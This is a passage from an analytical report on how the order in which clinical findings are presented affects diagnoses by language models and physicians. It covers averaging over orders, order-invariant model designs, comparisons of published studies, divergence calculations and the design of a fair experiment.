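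The logarithmic penalty is large when the model gives the true diagnosis a low probability, so the penalty for the averaged probability is never greater than the average penalty for single orders. In the example, it is 0.92 compared with 1.17, because averaging reduces the effect of the two orders in which the model almost ruled out the right disease. Averaging can therefore improve the probabilities even when it makes the leading diagnosis wrong.

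Software can make the answer independent of the order in which information arrives by sorting the blocks into one fixed order before the model receives them. This needs only a single run, so it takes much less computation than averaging. Bateni and Abdolali's hybrid system does something similar by putting extracted findings into fixed places in a table. But the result then depends entirely on how well the model handles the chosen order, and the best order in Hager and colleagues' experiment differed between models and diseases. Averaging is worth the extra computation only if it gives better diagnoses than a good fixed order.

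No published clinical study appears to have tested this by averaging a model's answers over different orders of the same patient's findings. Hager and colleagues had six answers per patient from each model, enough for a majority vote, but they do not appear to have combined them.

In the nearest medical test, Sadanandan and Behzadan reordered the answer options instead, giving MedGemma 4B 1,000 exam questions with the options in four orders. The model's accuracy averaged 45.1% with a single order and rose to 49.0% with a majority vote across the four. It chose the same answer in all four orders for 70% of the questions, and the researchers suggest using disagreement as a sign that the model should not answer. However, in another of their experiments, they reported accuracies of only 20–27% when the options were shuffled or rotated. The two results are hard to reconcile, so one of the experiments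 may contain a scoring error.

Outside medicine, *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) compared averaging and voting over two, four and eight random orders. The two methods gave almost the same results. Going from two to eight orders changed the scores only slightly, so most of the benefit seems to come from the first few. If this also held for clinical cases, a few runs might be enough.

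A clinical test would need to compare the combined answers from several orders with those from the same number of runs in a single order. Combining repeated answers can improve accuracy even when the order stays the same, so without this comparison, some of the gain might have nothing to do with order. In a conversation, the model would also need to have all the evidence before answering in every run, for example because the question comes last.

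The alternative to combining runs is to change the model. *Set-LLM* (2025) replaces the causal mask and the usual position encoding with versions that treat the items as an unordered set. The output is then provably the same for every order of the items, and the model needs only one run. In the paper's tests, the redesigned models were at least as accurate as the originals on randomly ordered inputs.

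This approach requires access to the model's internals and further training, so hospitals could not apply it to a commercial model themselves. Guan and colleagues also warn that a related method, which changes the mask and positions of an existing model, runs the model under conditions slightly different from those it was trained for and may reduce its accuracy.

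## How far models and physicians can be compared

No published experiment appears to have given physicians and language models the same cases in several different orders. Hager and colleagues had four hospital doctors diagnose 80 of the study's abdominal pain cases. The patients came in random order, but the doctors saw each patient's information in the models' standard order, history first and imaging last. The doctors were 16 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the five models in this comparison. This doesn't show whether the doctors' diagnoses would change less than the models' if the information came in a different order, since even an accurate doctor could diagnose different patients correctly in each order.

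The study was also too small to test whether order affects doctors' diagnoses. Each doctor saw 20 patients with pancreatitis, so an 18-percentage-point drop, the largest range that any model showed, would have amounted to only three or four patients. The researchers ran each model 20 times on the 80 patients with different random seeds, but always in the same order.

### What the experiments measured

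The table compares the clearest experiment on physicians with the two main experiments on models.

| | Urinary infection questionnaire | Hospital records | Shuffled case reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | 315 physicians, one order each | 3 models, six orders each | 9 models, up to five orders each |
| Patients | 1 | 2,400 | 1,050 |
| Outcome | Stated probability of one disease | Diagnosis, right or wrong | Diagnosis or no answer, plus probabilities for ten diseases |
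| What is compared | Group averages | Accuracy on each disease | Two runs of the same case |
| Direction | Recency | Varies by model and disease | Not measured |

The difference in outcome measures is enough to make the results hard to compare. A tiny shift in probability can change which of two nearly tied diagnoses ranks first, so a disagreement rate of 20% in a model may reflect smaller shifts than the physicians' eight-point gap.

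The tasks also differ, because the physicians judged one common disease, while the models in the shuffling experiment worked on published case reports, which tend to describe unusual patients. The choice of cases can have a large effect even with the same model and measure. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, reversing the facts lowered the score by 32.5 points on 61 cases from one benchmark but by only 9.2 points on 20 cases from another. As explained earlier, part of each drop is not an order effect, but a threefold difference between sets of cases is still a reason to be cautious about comparing physicians on one patient with models on a thousand others.

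Models and physicians differ in memory, which affects both their judgments and the design of the experiments. A model can draw on the full text of every earlier finding when it answers, whereas a physician has to remember the findings or look back. Physicians may also remember a case they have already read, so experimenters usually give each order to different people. A model starts each new conversation with no memory of the last one, so experimenters can give it the same case in each order and compare its answers.

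The shuffling experiment was unlikely to show a recency effect, because all the orders of a case ended with the same findings. But in the urinary infection experiment, the orders differed in which set of findings came last.

### Converting the physicians' result

The physicians' final averages were 50.9% and 59.1%. In odds, these differ by a factor of

$$\frac{0.591/0.409}{0.509/0.491}\approx\frac{1.445}{1.037}\approx 1.39$$

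Changing the order therefore shifted the average about as much as adding one weak finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.39.

The averages can also be turned into a Jensen–Shannon divergence with two outcomes, infection and no infection. The midpoint of the two distributions is 55% and 45%, so

$$\tfrac12\left[0.509\ln\tfrac{0.509}{0.55}+0.491\ln\tfrac{0.491}{0.45}\right]+\tfrac12\left[0.591\ln\tfrac{0.591}{0.55}+0.409\ln\tfrac{0.409}{0.45}\right]\approx 0.0034$$

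Feng and colleagues reported average divergences of 0.009 to 0.044 for their nine models, about 3 to 13 times the figure for physicians. Both sets of figures use natural logarithms, but it would still be a mistake to conclude from them that order affected the models' probabilities more.

The main problem is that the physicians' figure compares group averages, in which individual changes can cancel out. Suppose one order led every physician to 51%, while the other order led half of them to 81% and half to 37%. The averages would be 51% and 59%, close to those in the experiment, and their divergence would still be about 0.003. But the divergence for individual physicians would average 0.031, about nine times as much and well within the models' range. Feng and colleagues calculated the models' divergence for each pair of runs before averaging, so opposite shifts could not cancel out.

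The published averages do not show how much cancelling took place among the physicians, but individual physicians disagreed widely. With two groups of roughly equal size, a gap of 8.2 points and a p-value of 0.03 imply that individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 33 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is then roughly 1 to 16 points. The divergence between the true averages could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 0.012, which is above the lowest figure for a model.

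The divergence also depends on the number of possible diagnoses. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 50% under both orders, but gives the other 50% to one wrong diagnosis under the first order and to a different one under the second. With ten candidate diagnoses, the divergence is 0.347. If all the wrong diagnoses are merged into one outcome, it is zero. The physicians' figure is based on only two outcomes, so it cannot include shifts from one wrong diagnosis to another.

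Another difference works in the opposite direction. Feng and colleagues measured the models' probabilities just after the decisive finding, when many cases were nearly settled, whereas the physicians' final probabilities were close to 50%. Multiplying the odds by the same factor of 1.39 would raise a probability of 90% only to 92.6%, with a divergence of about 0.001. A model as sensitive to order as the physicians could therefore have a lower divergence.

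### Studies of physicians and models together

*Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI* (Nadkarni and Omar, 2026) compared 47 clinicians and medical students with 22 models on the same 21 short cases, each with and without a misleading detail. It didn't test the order of information. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, cough and muscle pain for five days, most probably from an ordinary respiratory infection. The added detail is a recent trip to Nigeria, which suggests malaria.

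When the case included the detail, the human participants chose the misleading diagnosis 27.8% of the time and the models chose it 84.9% of the time. Without the detail, both chose it about 2% of the time or less. The researchers randomised the order of the answer options but did not vary where the detail appeared in the case, and they report no results by position. The study therefore shows that the models were easier to mislead on these cases, but not whether they were more sensitive to order.

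Even that gap depends on which cases are compared. On the 21 shared cases, the detail increased how often the three leading models chose the misleading diagnosis by 59 points, compared with 26 points for the clinicians. On the full set of 100 cases, most of which no clinician saw, the models' increase was 28 points. The clinicians might also have been harder to mislead on the other cases, so the similar figures of 28 and 26 points do not show that they and the leading models are equally susceptible.

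Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested for primacy, but only in models. GPT-4 listed pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, as a possible diagnosis 100% of the time when the case opened with the patient coughing up blood, and 26% of the time when it opened with the patient's chronic lung disease. Wang and Redelmeier found that the biases they tested were generally larger in the models than in earlier studies of practising clinicians.

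*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) compares its results with those of other researchers' experiments. The "clinicians" in its own experiment were 500 characters that language models played. GPT-4's answers in different roles are not independent opinions, so collecting 500 of them can make an effect look more certain than it is.

Physicians have shown a similar gap. In *Framing of clinical information affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy* (2019), all the doctors considered pulmonary embolism when the case description pointed towards it, and half did when it pointed away. The difference was 50 percentage points, compared with 74 for GPT-4. But the two descriptions differed in how they presented and emphasised the facts, as McCoin (2019) explains in *Framing Bias*, so order can't explain all of the doctors' gap.

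*Ask WhAI* (2025) is also not evidence about physicians, because all of its specialists were language models. These simulated specialists saw the same patient in different orders. The rheumatologist's belief scores were higher when the patient had seen the neurologist before the psychiatrist than when the psychiatrist came first.

Some critics reject the usual comparisons altogether. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that written cases handicap physicians, who normally work with patients in front of them. This objection is serious for claims about accuracy but weaker for order effects. An order experiment compares physicians with other physicians who read the same text in a different order, so a handicap that lowers everyone's accuracy equally would cancel out. The written format would still distort the results if it made physicians more or less sensitive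 to order than they are when examining a patient.

### A fair test

A fair test would give models and physicians the same cases in the same orders. Each finding would include the time it occurred, and the researchers would choose the cases before seeing how any model handled them. Models and physicians would answer only after seeing the whole case, with the earlier findings still visible to reduce the difference in memory. A second version could hide the earlier findings from the physicians to measure how much memory matters.

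Each physician would read a given case in only one order, assigned at random. Over many cases, each physician would see some in one order and some in the other, so that a few unusually cautious or confident people could not create a difference between the orders. Each model would diagnose every case many times in every order, in a new conversation each time.

In a direct comparison, models and physicians would both give a probability for every candidate diagnosis and then choose one. Everyone would have to answer the questions in the same order, because question order can also affect the answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models' probability estimates changed substantially depending on whether they estimated likelihoods before or after the prior and final probabilities. Everyone would also need the same instructions. When Nadkarni and Omar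 told the three leading models to give priority to common causes, the models chose the misleading diagnosis in 25.6% of the 100 cases instead of 50.7%.

The same calculation can then serve for physicians and models. Let p(y) be the share of physicians, or of one model's runs, that give diagnosis y under one order, and q(y) the share under the other. The disagreement between orders, minus the average disagreement within an order, is

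$$\Big(1-\sum_y p(y)\,q(y)\Big)-\Big(1-\tfrac12\sum_y p(y)^2-\tfrac12\sum_y q(y)^2\Big)=\tfrac12\sum_y\big(p(y)-q(y)\big)^2$$

For example, suppose 70% of physicians diagnose pneumonia and 30% heart failure when they see the information in one order, and half diagnose each when they see it in the other. Two physicians who saw different orders disagree 50% of the time. Two who saw the same order disagree 46% of the time on average, so the excess due to order is four percentage points. Subtracting the same-order rate removes ordinary disagreement between physicians and random variation between a model's runs.

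Comparing groups of physicians who read the cases in different orders cannot detect changes that cancel out within a group. If order moved as many physicians from pneumonia to heart failure as from heart failure to pneumonia, the comparison would show no effect. Asking the same physicians to reread the cases in the other order, after enough months to forget them, would help detect such changes. Some would also need to reread the cases in the original order, because people change their minds for other reasons too.

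If physicians' estimates vary as widely as in the urinary infection experiment, the test would need about 550 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point gap in a single case. Having 50 physicians read 12 cases each would be more practical, and would give 600 judgments covering more than one patient. But answers from the same physician are not fully independent, and averaging over cases works only if the effect has a consistent direction that the researchers specified in advance.

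### Do similar effects have similar causes?

If such a test found the same recency effect in models and physicians, one could argue that the cause must also be the same, since models learn from human writing and may pick up human habits of judgment.

Wang and Redelmeier's results only partly support this argument. GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases they tested. The exception was the tendency to ignore how common a disease is, which earlier studies had found in clinicians. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, showed a different pattern of biases, some of them opposite to those of people. Both models presumably learned from large amounts of human writing, so imitation alone doesn't explain why they differed.

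Order effects may also have different causes in models and physicians, such as the causal mask in models and fading concentration in physicians. Even for physicians, two different theories fit the average estimates for urinary infection, so a matching pattern of final estimates can't identify the cause.

Comparing explanations can mislead for the same reason. When clinicians in Nadkarni and Omar's study chose the misleading diagnosis, they attributed 61% of those choices to fixing on a detail of the case. The models mentioned the misleading detail in 59% of their explanations for cases that contained it. These similar percentages measure different things, because the first comes from clinicians' own accounts of their wrong answers and the second from an automatic word search of the models' explanations for both right and wrong answers.

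Changing the conditions is a better way to compare causes. If physicians and models share a cause, whatever weakens the effect in one should usually weaken it in the other. Curley and colleagues reduced primacy in medical students by warning them that they would have to recall what they had seen. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2025), a warning about biases made a GPT model discuss them more than 100 times as often but reduced its overall bias by only 6.9%. The warnings and tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a fair test could give physicians and models the same warning.

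A study could also check whether the same cases produce the largest order effects in physicians and in models. A match would be some evidence for a shared cause, but it could also arise because almost anything can change the diagnosis in a close case, where the leading diagnoses are about equally likely. The researchers would therefore need to compare equally close cases, measuring closeness with physicians and model runs not used to measure the order effects.
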